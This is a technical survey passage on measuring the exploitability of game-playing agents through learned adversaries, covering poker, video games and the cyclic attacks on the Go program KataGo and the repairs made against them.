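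Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2020) that a successful exploiter can look strange. An earlier team had used self-play to train the frozen agents, called victims, to control simulated robots in contests such as wrestling and penalty kicks. Gleave's team trained each exploiter with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training experience. They rewarded the exploiter for winning and penalized it for losing or drawing, but gave no reward for moving in any particular way.

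In a contest called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The exploiter played the blocker and won about 86% of games. It usually lay on the ground moving its limbs while the runner, which could easily have gone past, fell over by itself. Exploiters in other contests also won without learning the skills those contests seemed to require. The term *adversarial policy* now describes exploiters like these, which win by steering the frozen agent into mistakes.

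The normal runner fell because of what it observed, not because the blocker physically obstructed it. The researchers tested this by masking the runner's view of its opponent, replacing the numbers that describe the blocker's body with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in nearly every game, though it did worse than the normal runner against ordinary blockers. The adversarial blocker's unusual movements gave the normal runner's network inputs unlike anything in its training, and the network responded with bad moves.

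The masking test also shows that the 86% was due to the normal runner's policy and not to a contest that favours blockers, because a runner with less information almost always beat the same opponent.

The researchers then retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, and the runner learned to win. When they froze the new runner and trained another exploiter against it, that exploiter also succeeded, this time by tripping the runner. Retraining had removed one weakness but left the runner open to others. An old exploiter's low win rate is therefore weak evidence of how exploitable an agent is after training against it.

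The networks were small by later standards. The attack was also less successful in a contest between four-legged robots, whose bodies contribute fewer numbers to the opponent's observations. The experiment still changed how researchers thought about self-play, because the victims had already trained against many versions of their opponents.

### Solly and the three-player problem

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a private set of digits, and the players bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can have the digits counted or raise the bid one more time. After the count, the bidder collects 1 unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays 1 unit to each if it was wrong. Solly plays reduced versions of the game. Its main test uses three players with three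 digits each, drawn from 1 to 3.

The developers trained a DQN exploiter for each of the three seats, with two copies of Solly in the other two. Each exploiter had a small network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, and trained for a million steps. They did this for checkpoints from different stages of Solly's training. The exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. The most that any player could average is 2, by winning every round with a correct bid. Scores were similar across the three seats.

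Because the exploiters used the same method at every checkpoint, the fall from 1.0 to 0.25 is good evidence that Solly became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat. It is weaker evidence of how far Solly's true exploitability fell, since the exploiters may have fallen further short of the best response as Solly's weaknesses became subtler. The developers also tried a DQN exploiter with layers four times as large, which did no better. The network was therefore probably not too small, but a different algorithm might still have found a stronger exploit.

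In the three-player game, three copies of Solly would average zero over the three seats, because the payoffs sum to zero in every round. The exploiter's average score of about 0.25 is therefore what a player gains on average by switching from Solly's policy to the exploiter's, so NashConv is at least $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. If the measured average is accurate, three copies of Solly are not in equilibrium.

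It gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on what Solly might lose at a table with two opponents. The guarantee that an equilibrium policy offers in two-player zero-sum games doesn't hold with three players, because two opponents can hurt the third by playing in compatible ways, even unintentionally. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that Solly won about 9 units per 100 hands in two-player games against o3, a language model from OpenAI, but lost about 3 per 100 against two copies of o3 at once. One copy won 15 per 100 and the other lost 12. The developers suspect that the copies helped each other unintentionally. Both bid predictably according to their cards, so the copy that played before Solly could infer the other copy's hand from the bidding.

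In the two-player version, which is easier to interpret, the exploiter won 12 ± 3 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands. This is clearly above zero, and it is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability if the exploiter played each seat equally often. Elite human players won 4 ± 10 units per 100 hands over only 100 hands, which is compatible with Solly being the better player.

### Exploiters in video games

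*Reinforcement Learning* uses exploiters in two sets of experiments. The first compares ways of training agents for six simple two-player video games, five of them Atari games, and tests the agents with DQN exploiters. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner to avoid contact. An average opponent may never find such an agent, but the exploiter learned to reach it and hit it repeatedly. The exploiter scored about 99 against the best self-play agent.

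Against an agent trained with Nash-DQN, the thesis's own method, the exploiter scored about −90 in Boxing. The thesis treats these games as symmetric, so a copy of the frozen agent playing the other side would average zero, about 90 points better than the exploiter. The result shows that Nash-DQN was hard for this exploiter to beat. But because the exploiter did so much worse than an available baseline, its score doesn't rule out an undiscovered weakness in the agent, although the thesis presents negative scores as a sign that an agent can't be exploited. Most of the Nash-DQN agents remained hard to exploit when the exploiters trained for longer, but the one in Double Dunk, a basketball game, did not.

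The second set of experiments, which first appeared at a conference in 2024, uses Street Fighter II. Both players control the same character, Ryu, so neither side has an advantage in principle. The thesis trains agents with five two-player methods and keeps the agent with the highest Elo rating on each side of the screen. To measure an agent's *practical exploitability*, the thesis freezes that agent, trains a PPO exploiter on the other side until the exploiter's results stop improving, and reports the exploiter's win rate.

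| How the frozen agent learned | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Both sides learning independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Against the built-in computer opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |

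An agent that nobody could beat more than half the time would score 50% on this measure instead of zero. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, as in the earlier examples, and there are no draws, a win rate of $p$ means that exploitability is at least $2p - 1$. The league-trained agents' 94% then gives a lower bound of 0.88 out of a possible 1.

On the left side, league training produced an agent rated 600 Elo points above the one from independent learning, yet exploiters beat both almost every time. The thesis concludes that two-player training makes agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent alone. The results mostly support this, but several differences are no larger than the margins of error, which reach 5 percentage points, and the left-side agent from fictitious self-play did no better than the one that had never trained against a learning opponent.

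The stronger finding is that every agent lost heavily to an exploiter. The agents defended against some human attacks, but human testers could also beat them fairly consistently by blocking and then kicking low at the right moment.

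## Exploiters that search with the frozen agent's own policy

DQN and PPO exploiters learn only from the moves the frozen agent makes. Researchers who test their own agent can also query its policy in any situation and read off the probability of every move. ISMCTS-BR, the exploiter from *Approximate Exploitability*, uses this access to plan ahead. Before each move, it simulates many continuations of the game and samples the agent's replies from the agent's own policy.

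Like local best response, ISMCTS-BR uses the agent's policy to infer its likely cards, but it replaces the one-step look-ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS is a planning method that spends most of its simulations on the moves that have done well so far. ISMCTS-BR also replaces the check-or-call rule with a neural network that learns how games against this agent turn out. The "IS" stands for "information set", another term for information state.

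### How the search picks a move

When the exploiter has to move at information state $s$, it runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one has four steps:

1. Draw a history $h$ that fits $s$, including the agent's hidden cards, according to the odds given the agent's policy.
2. Play forward from $h$. The exploiter's moves follow a selection rule called PUCB, the agent's moves come from its policy, and chance events follow the rules of the game.
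3. Stop at the first situation that is not yet in the search tree, add it to the tree, and take the network's estimate of the final result. If the game ends first, take the actual payoff.
4. Add this result to the running totals for every move the exploiter made along the way.

After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its real move according to how often the simulations tried each one.

The odds in the first step are those of the earlier formula for $\Pr(h \mid s_i)$. In poker, the exploiter can keep them current with Bayes' rule, one move at a time. At the start of a hand, all the hands that the agent could hold are equally likely. Whenever the agent makes a move $a$, the exploiter updates its belief $b(x)$ in each possible hand $x$:

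$$b_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{b(x)\,\pi_{-i}(a \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} b(x')\,\pi_{-i}(a \mid x')}.$$

Here $\pi_{-i}(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent would make that move with hand $x$. In the earlier poker example, the frozen agent's first bet raised the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 75%. Suppose the exploiter calls, and the agent bets again with all its strong hands and half of its remaining weak ones. The probability of a strong hand is then $0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5)$, or about 86%.

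The exploiter needs this calculation only for its current information state. Deeper in the tree, the simulations adjust the odds automatically, because the simulated agent also bets its strong hands more often. If the exploiter starts its simulations after the first bet, the agent will have a strong hand in about 86% of those that reach a second bet.

The PUCB rule in the second step picks the move with the highest value of

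$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried move $a$ at $s$, $W(s,a)$ is the sum of their results, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the exploiter's network gives the move before any search, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and the network gave calling 60% and folding 40%. After 100 visits, 80 simulations have called, with an average result of 0.1 chips, and 20 have folded, with an average of 0. Calling then scores $0.1 + 0.6 \times 10/81 \approx 0.17$ and folding scores $0 + 0.4 \times 10/21 \approx 0.19$. The next simulation folds, although calling has the better average, because folding has had fewer trials.

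### Why the odds have to be right

Ordinary information set MCTS samples the hidden cards without a Bayesian update. *Approximate Exploitability* notes that this works in practice against basic agents but does not converge to a best response.

For example, suppose that after the poker agent's first bet, calling wins 2 chips against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one. The agent's hand is weak with probability 0.25, so calling earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.25$ chips on average and the exploiter should fold. A search that samples weak and strong hands equally often instead estimates the value of calling as $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the exploiter always calls. Running more simulations doesn't correct this error, because the estimate converges to 0.5.

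Starting every simulation from the agent's real cards would be worse because it would break the lower bound. Here the search would call only against weak hands and earn $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ chips per bet, even though no legal strategy can average more than zero.

ISMCTS-BR keeps one set of totals per information state. Simulations with different hidden cards share these totals, so the exploiter has to find one move that does well against the whole mixture. If the tree kept separate totals for the opponent's strong and weak hands, each simulated exploiter would play as though it could see the hand it was facing, and the search would overvalue positions where that knowledge matters. This error can occur even when the search deals new cards each time.

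### Training the network

The exploiter learns from complete games against the frozen agent. For each of its turns it stores the share of simulations that tried each move, $m(a)$, and the final result of the game, $z$. The network has weights $\theta$ and produces an estimated result $v$ and a probability $p(a)$ for every move. Training reduces the loss given in *Approximate Exploitability*:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a m(a) \log p(a) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

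The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's choices. If the network gave calling a probability of 20% and the search spent 70% of its simulations on it, training pushes that probability towards 70%. The last term discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A better network makes the next searches more accurate, and those searches give the network better examples to learn from.

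AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learns with the same loss but from games against itself, whereas in ISMCTS-BR only one side learns. The ISMCTS-BR network receives only the information state, never the hidden cards, so its estimate is an average over all the hands the frozen agent might hold. Because the results come from games against that one agent, the estimate also reflects the mistakes it tends to make later in the game.

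### Memory and computing costs

Computing the exact posterior requires keeping in memory a probability for every hidden state that fits the exploiter's observations. This is easy in hold'em, where there are 1,326 possible two-card hands. If the agent instead held 13 of 39 cards that the exploiter couldn't see, there would be about 8.1 billion possible hands, and the exploiter would have to know what the agent would do with each of them every time the agent moved.

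Querying the agent can take a lot of computation even when the list is short. Lisý and Bowling estimate that local best response, when it considers $n$ bet sizes, generally needs up to $1{,}326n + 1$ times as much computation as an ordinary match. This falls to about $n + 1$ times if the agent computes its strategy for all hands at once, as some poker programs do near the end of a hand. ISMCTS-BR also queries the agent for its replies during simulations. If the agent is slow, the search can query a fast imitation of it instead.

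A learned exploiter is hard to justify in small games. The first version of *Approximate Exploitability* reports that computing an exact best response in Leduc poker took 30 microseconds, while the learned exploiter took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. But the learned exploiter also runs on games where the exact calculation is impossible.

One way around the memory limit is to learn the odds as well. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) describes Generative Best Response (GenBR), which adds a network that takes an information state and generates a plausible full history. During training, the simulator has the true history of every game, so the network can learn from pairs of information states and the histories behind them. When the exploiter plays, the network receives only the information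 state, so the exploiter gains no information that the rules hide from it.

GenBR can also handle an agent that secretly picks one of several policies at the start of each game. After generating a history, it uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy the agent is probably following. Li and colleagues mainly used GenBR to train agents for a negotiation game, which is not zero-sum, so their results give little evidence of how tight its bounds would be against a strong poker program.

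### Two AlphaZero agents in Go

Go has no hidden information, so there is only one possible history to sample, and ISMCTS-BR reduces to ordinary MCTS with the agent's replies taken from its policy. The researchers tested it on two agents they had trained with AlphaZero's method, which differed in how their networks learned to evaluate positions. AlphaZero MSE learned to predict the final result of the game, as in the original program. AlphaZero TD25 learned from a 25-step temporal-difference error, which compares the network's estimate for a position with its estimate 25 moves later.

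Both agents ran 800 search simulations before each move, but the exploiter predicted their replies using only the *policy head*, the part of the network that proposes moves before any search. Running a search for every predicted reply would have taken hundreds of times as much computation. When an agent's search corrected a bad proposal from its network, the exploiter could therefore prepare for a mistake the agent would not make.

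AlphaZero MSE won only 23.25% of its head-to-head games against AlphaZero TD25, which puts its rating about 207 Elo points lower. Yet by the end of training, ISMCTS-BR was winning about 40% of its games against TD25 and only about 20% against MSE. *Approximate Exploitability* concludes that MSE was less exploitable, and warns that a developer who chose between the two agents by head-to-head results alone could deploy the more exploitable one.

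The warning is sound in general, but these figures don't establish which agent was more exploitable. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the exploiter played both colours equally often, win rates of 40% and 20% give lower bounds of −0.2 and −0.6, which add no information because they are negative. TD25 did best against MSE in this comparison, and its 76.75% win rate puts MSE's exploitability at 0.535 or more. The 20% and 40% show which agent was harder for this exploiter to beat in a training run of this length.

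The researchers then used a curriculum, first training the exploiter against an AlphaZero agent that ran one simulation per move. They trained the resulting network further against the same agent with 10 simulations, then 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. At the end, the exploiter won about 90% of its games, which gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.8.

The curriculum probably helped for two reasons. First, an agent with one simulation plays almost exactly as its policy head suggests, so the exploiter's predictions are nearly right at first and get worse only gradually. Second, the exploiter wins some games early on. In 2020 the researchers had blamed failed chess runs on an exploiter that never won and so had nothing to learn from. The curriculum may also have given the exploiter more training in total, which would account for part of the gain. Either way, the earlier results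 had fallen far short of what the same algorithm could achieve.

In the first version of *Approximate Exploitability*, the exploiter won through computer scoring. It played against an earlier AlphaZero agent until the board was almost full, then both players passed, which ended the game, and the exploiter won the count. The agent predicted a win until the very end. Its network gave passing such a low probability that its search hardly considered the move until late in the game, and then the network rated the result as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23 (0 is a loss and 1 a win), but passing had already received so many search visits that the agent passed anyway. The researchers suspected that the agent had met such positions only at the start of its training and had since forgotten that they lead to a loss.

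Most researchers lack the resources to run these experiments. Each one in the final paper used roughly 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play games and four older TPUv2 chips to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, or about 205 million positions in total. The AlphaZero setup that the researchers copied used 800,000 steps.

### The Slumbot comparison

*Approximate Exploitability* also tested ISMCTS-BR in no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, the program that came second in the 2016 poker competition. The exploiter could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in, and it won 1,259 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling's local best response had won 522 mbb/h from Slumbot when it could only fold or call, and 763 with 56 bet sizes. It won as much as 4,020 when they made it check or call in the first two betting rounds to keep it from betting too early.

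ISMCTS-BR had no such restriction, so the paper compares its 1,259 with the 522 and 763 and counts the result as an improvement. But the two exploiters didn't play the same bot. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied the data files for the 2016 program, and the researchers ran them with newer code and a configuration that he believed was the best match.

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, made a fairer comparison possible. They obtained the version of Slumbot that ISMCTS-BR had played, which Jackson confirmed was different from the one in the original tests of local best response. They reran local best response against this version and also tested their own method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR). CDBR uses the frozen agent's policy to look a limited number of moves ahead. Beyond that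 point, it estimates the result as if both sides played optimally.

| Exploiter | Slumbot version | Options | First two rounds | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Original | Fold, call | Free | 522 ± 50 |
| Local best response | Original | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Free | 763 ± 84 |
| Local best response | Original | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Check or call only | 3,763 ± 104 |
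| Local best response | Original | Fold, call, pot, everything | Check or call only | 4,020 ± 115 |
| ISMCTS-BR | Reproduction | Fold, call, pot, everything | Free | 1,259 |
| Local best response | Reproduction | Fold, call, pot, everything | Free | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR | Reproduction | Fold, call, pot, everything | Free | 1,774 ± 137 |

Against the same bot and with the same options, ISMCTS-BR did no better than local best response, a far simpler method that needs no training. ISMCTS-BR's result of 1,259 is within the margin of error for local best response. CDBR beat both. The ISMCTS-BR result has no published margin of error, but Milec and colleagues consider CDBR's lead over it statistically significant if ISMCTS-BR played more than 50,000 hands.

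In the rerun, forced waiting no longer helped local best response against the reproduction, so the large early figures, including the 4,020, may depend on a feature of the original bot that the reproduction lacks. The 4,020 therefore may not mean that ISMCTS-BR missed more than two-thirds of what a cruder exploiter could find. The best lower bound in the table for the reproduction is CDBR's 1,774 mbb/h, more than twice what the bot would lose by folding every hand.

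ISMCTS-BR has the advantage of working in many games without expert rules. In games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, its estimates were usually close to the exact values. Against Slumbot, it would have needed better training or a longer search to match CDBR.

### How far to follow the agent's policy

Because of CDBR's assumption about optimal play, its estimates for later positions depend on the game and not on the agent. Researchers can therefore train them once and use them to test any number of agents, while ISMCTS-BR has to train again for each new one. The drawback is that CDBR can't plan to exploit mistakes beyond its search depth.

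*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) demonstrates this with a tiny version of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a 2×2 board, and the players take turns to shoot. The frozen agent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so the exploiter can win every game by hiding its ship there. When CDBR looked one or two of the agent's moves ahead, it averaged only the game value, 0.25 per game. It found the winning corner only when it looked three moves ahead.

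Their own method, adapting beyond depth-limit (ABD), also stops its search after a few moves. There it lets the exploiter choose from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game, and estimates what each would earn against the frozen agent by playing out sample games. Because the agent's policy is fixed, a single backward pass through the search tree then finds the best plan available. ABD won every game in the 2×2 version at all search depths.

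The difference can be large in poker too. One test agent in Leduc poker only checked or folded in the first betting round. In the second it bet whenever it could, but folded if its only choices were to fold or call. CDBR earned 1 chip per hand against this agent and ABD earned 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated strategies the two were much closer, at 2.475 and 2.536, presumably because a random player also makes many mistakes within the search depth.

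ABD also found the safe corner on a 5×5 board with two ships, a game with more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible histories. To see how much sampling this took, the researchers let the agent shoot at the corner 5% of the time. ABD picked the right placement in 83 of 100 trials with one sample game per position, and in all 100 with five. But the researchers had planted the weakness and chosen the short lists of strategies by hand. Finding an unknown weakness in a strong agent is harder, because a useful reply may not be on the list.

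A search can also use the agent's policy only as a first guess, as *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2023) does with an adapted AlphaZero-style learner. At the frozen agent's turns, the agent's policy supplies the starting probabilities $P(s,a)$ in the selection rule, but the search then shifts towards whichever replies turn out best for the agent. With unlimited simulations, it would converge to a best response against a perfect player. The researchers chose this design because an exploiter that relies completely on a model of its opponent can do badly if the model is wrong.

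This caution is a drawback when measuring exploitability. Suppose a move wins unless the agent finds one particular reply, which it overlooks nine times out of ten. ISMCTS-BR values the move at its true win rate of 90% and plays it. BRExIt's search gradually concentrates on the good reply and ends up rejecting the move.

Even so, the policy was useful as a first guess. Hernandez and colleagues trained Connect Four exploiters against two frozen PPO agents and a random alternation of the two, with ten 48-hour runs per setup. An exploiter with access to the agent's true policy had a better than 97% chance of outperforming the standard method, which assumes that the opponent plays like the learner. If the exploiter had to learn a model of the agent from its moves, the chance was still above 90%. Learning to predict the agent's moves without using the predictions in the search made the exploiter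 worse than the standard one. All these tests used a single game with no hidden information, and none of the exploiters drew the agent's replies directly from its policy as ISMCTS-BR does.

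## Learned adversaries against superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which many professionals use to analyse their games. They chose a target whose strength was easier to judge than that of the AlphaZero agents that ISMCTS-BR attacked, which had never played a human.

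KataGo, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches, and with a single visit it plays directly from the network, without search. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, is superhuman beyond 128 visits, and is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human at 512 visits.

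In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In these experiments White received 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there were no draws.

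### Modelling KataGo inside the search

The researchers froze KataGo and trained an exploiter against it, using KataGo's own training software. The exploiter started from a random network, much smaller than KataGo's, and learned only from positions where it was to move. They allowed themselves to query KataGo's network on any position, but not to read its weights.

The exploiter's search method, adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), uses the same idea as ISMCTS-BR, which another team developed at about the same time. On KataGo's turns in a simulated game, A-MCTS uses a model of KataGo to choose the move. It also averages its value estimates only over finished games and positions where the exploiter is to move, because those are the only unfinished positions its network was trained to evaluate.

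Wang and colleagues tested three models of KataGo:

| Variant | How it predicts KataGo's reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Samples from the moves that KataGo's network proposes | Lowest |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages the proposals over rotated and mirrored boards, as KataGo does | Up to 8 times as much per reply |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs KataGo's own search for every reply | Multiplied by the number of visits in that search |

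An exploiter that makes 600 visits per move and fully simulates KataGo's 4,096-visit search would need about 2.5 million visits per move. The researchers therefore trained with A-MCTS-S, which models KataGo as if it did not search. Timbers and colleagues took the same shortcut, which leaves the lower bound valid.

How much the shortcut weakens an exploiter varies. An early one, trained only against KataGo without search, won 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used A-MCTS-S, and 88% when it used A-MCTS-R. The best later exploiter did equally well with either method against KataGo with up to 128 visits. Against KataGo with a million visits, it lost 9 of 50 games, and in 5 of those it blundered after reaching a winning position. When the researchers replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R, simulating 100 visits of KataGo's search was enough to find the right move in three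 of them, and simulating 100,000 was enough in all five.

A random network loses every game to KataGo, so the researchers trained the exploiter on a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents, using old checkpoints published by KataGo's developers. The longer of the two curricula began with a small, early network and moved through eleven checkpoints, all without search. It then kept the last checkpoint and raised its search budget from 2 visits to 131,072, mostly by doubling. The exploiter moved to the next opponent once it was winning more than half its games, or three-quarters in the later stages. It could learn something even while losing, because KataGo's software also trains the network on side tasks, such as predicting who will own each point on the board.

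### Winning by passing

The first exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after 20 days' worth of training on a single V100 graphics processor. It secured one corner and left some stones in the area that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, the exploiter passed too, and the exploiter won on the count. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points one move before it lost by 86.

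The count follows the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs use because the rules require no judgement. An empty area belongs to a player only if no opposing stones border it, so a few hopeless stones can deprive KataGo of a large territory. The researchers' version of the rules first removes opposing stones from areas that the owner could not lose even by passing on every turn, but KataGo had not yet made its territory that secure. Two people would agree that the stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win.

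Some critics therefore suggested that KataGo passed because its training or its settings led it to play as people do. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every option meant for human play. KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to use, and those rules were at least as common in its training as any other set. Its network also receives the rules as an input, so it should have kept playing.

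The reply justifies the bound for Go with Tromp-Taylor scoring, but not for Go as people score it, where KataGo would win from the same final positions. The trick also takes little skill. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random. A little search largely defeats the trick, and even with A-MCTS-R the trained exploiter won only 8% of games once KataGo had 16 visits.

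The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every other legal move was inside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original in ordinary play, and it won all 1,000 games against the exploiter. Judged by this opponent alone, KataGo had gone from almost completely exploitable to apparently safe. The researchers trained a second exploiter against the patched version.

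### The cyclic attack

The second exploiter wins by capturing a large group, so its wins don't depend on the scoring rules. It starts by placing a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring. The exploiter then encircles the ring from outside, over the course of a hundred moves or more, and captures it.

In a typical game that a strong player on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, reasonably, because the exploiter had opened poorly. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. Usually KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

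The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. The researchers built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken ring. The change barely affected the score and did not alter the best move or the safety of any group, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

The exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, the exploiter won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. If each side played Black equally often, the 97.3% win rate gives a lower bound on the original version's exploitability of about 0.95 out of a possible 1. No human or program had publicly exposed a comparable weakness in KataGo's years of use.

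KataGo's results against the exploiter improved only slowly with more search. The exploiter still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 when it had ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

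Training this exploiter took about 2,200 GPU-days, at most 14% of what KataGo's own training had taken. Stopping too early would have been easy. At around 220 million training steps, the exploiter was using a different method that regularly beat a version of KataGo that did not search, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It began to beat strong searchers consistently only towards the end of the run, at 545 million steps.

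A deterministic Go program can be fully exploitable through a single repeatable winning line, but the cyclic attack is more than a memorised line. The unchanged exploiter also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the exploiter was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

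People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. He beat it even after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional should beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

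### Losing to beginners

The exploiter is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games in a month on the KGS Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage there because it modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search. But it had also done badly against KataGo checkpoints other than those it was training on, so the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

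KataGo thus beats professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and beginners beat the exploiter. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this kind of cycle. A program that played better Go than KataGo would also have given a valid lower bound, but its wins would not have revealed a particular blind spot. The result also counts against an argument some researchers had made for self-play, that cycles in games such as Go become rarer as players improve. If that were so, a program as strong as KataGo should have had few left. Self-play instead produced a program that no human could beat in a normal game but whose training games probably contained very few large rings.

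### Repairs and retrained exploiters

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began training it to resist the attack by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions he had picked by hand from the exploiter's games. By May 2023, the original cyclic exploiter won 0 of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter against that network for another 1,155 GPU-days. Its win rate rose to 47% against the network at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring of stones.

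A win rate of 47% is too low to give a positive lower bound on exploitability. But it is strong evidence of a weakness in the Go program, because an adversary that plays this badly should lose every game.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new exploiters against each of three straightforward defences to test whether any would last.

The first was Wu's own repair, which by then had run for much longer and with more positions. Tseng and colleagues trained two exploiters against the December 2023 network. One used rings, and the other used a new trick, the *gift attack*, which sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so a group of the exploiter's stones that had seemed dead survives. In February 2024,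 Wu added positions from both exploiters to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another exploiter that used rings, and it beat the May 2024 network.

For the second defence, they ran nine rounds of attack and repair themselves. Starting from the 2022 network, they alternated between training KataGo against the current exploiter and training the exploiter against the new KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the exploiter and the rest were self-play.

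The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which KataGo and its rivals had all used, with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. One theory was that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

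| Frozen agent | Exploiter trained against it | Exploiter's wins (frozen agent's visits) | GPU-days: exploiter / frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% (512) | 1,865 / 33,482 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 4,476 / 33,482 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 3,671 / 41,511 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 7,337 / 28,296 |
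| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,401 / 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 2,632 / 563 |

The compute totals include the training of any earlier exploiter that the new one started from. This is why the exploiter in the last row seems to have taken more compute to train than the program it beat. Adapting the original cyclic exploiter to the transformer took only about 400 of the total 2,632 GPU-days.

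All three defences did well against old exploiters. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's adversarial training produced an agent that never lost to the original cyclic exploiter. The nine-round KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the exploiters it had trained against, and the transformer, which had no special training, lost 2.5% to the original exploiter at 512 visits. As with the retrained runner in You Shall Not Pass, an old exploiter's low win rate revealed little about the repaired agent's worst case.

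The new exploiters were mostly variations on the old one, with differences in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human could defend against several of them in the same way, by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured. Against the separately trained attack on the nine-round KataGo, a human would only need to avoid filling the last empty point next to their own group. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. In the nine-round experiment, the exploiters also took 18 times as much computing power as the repairs, which limited how many variations KataGo could train against.

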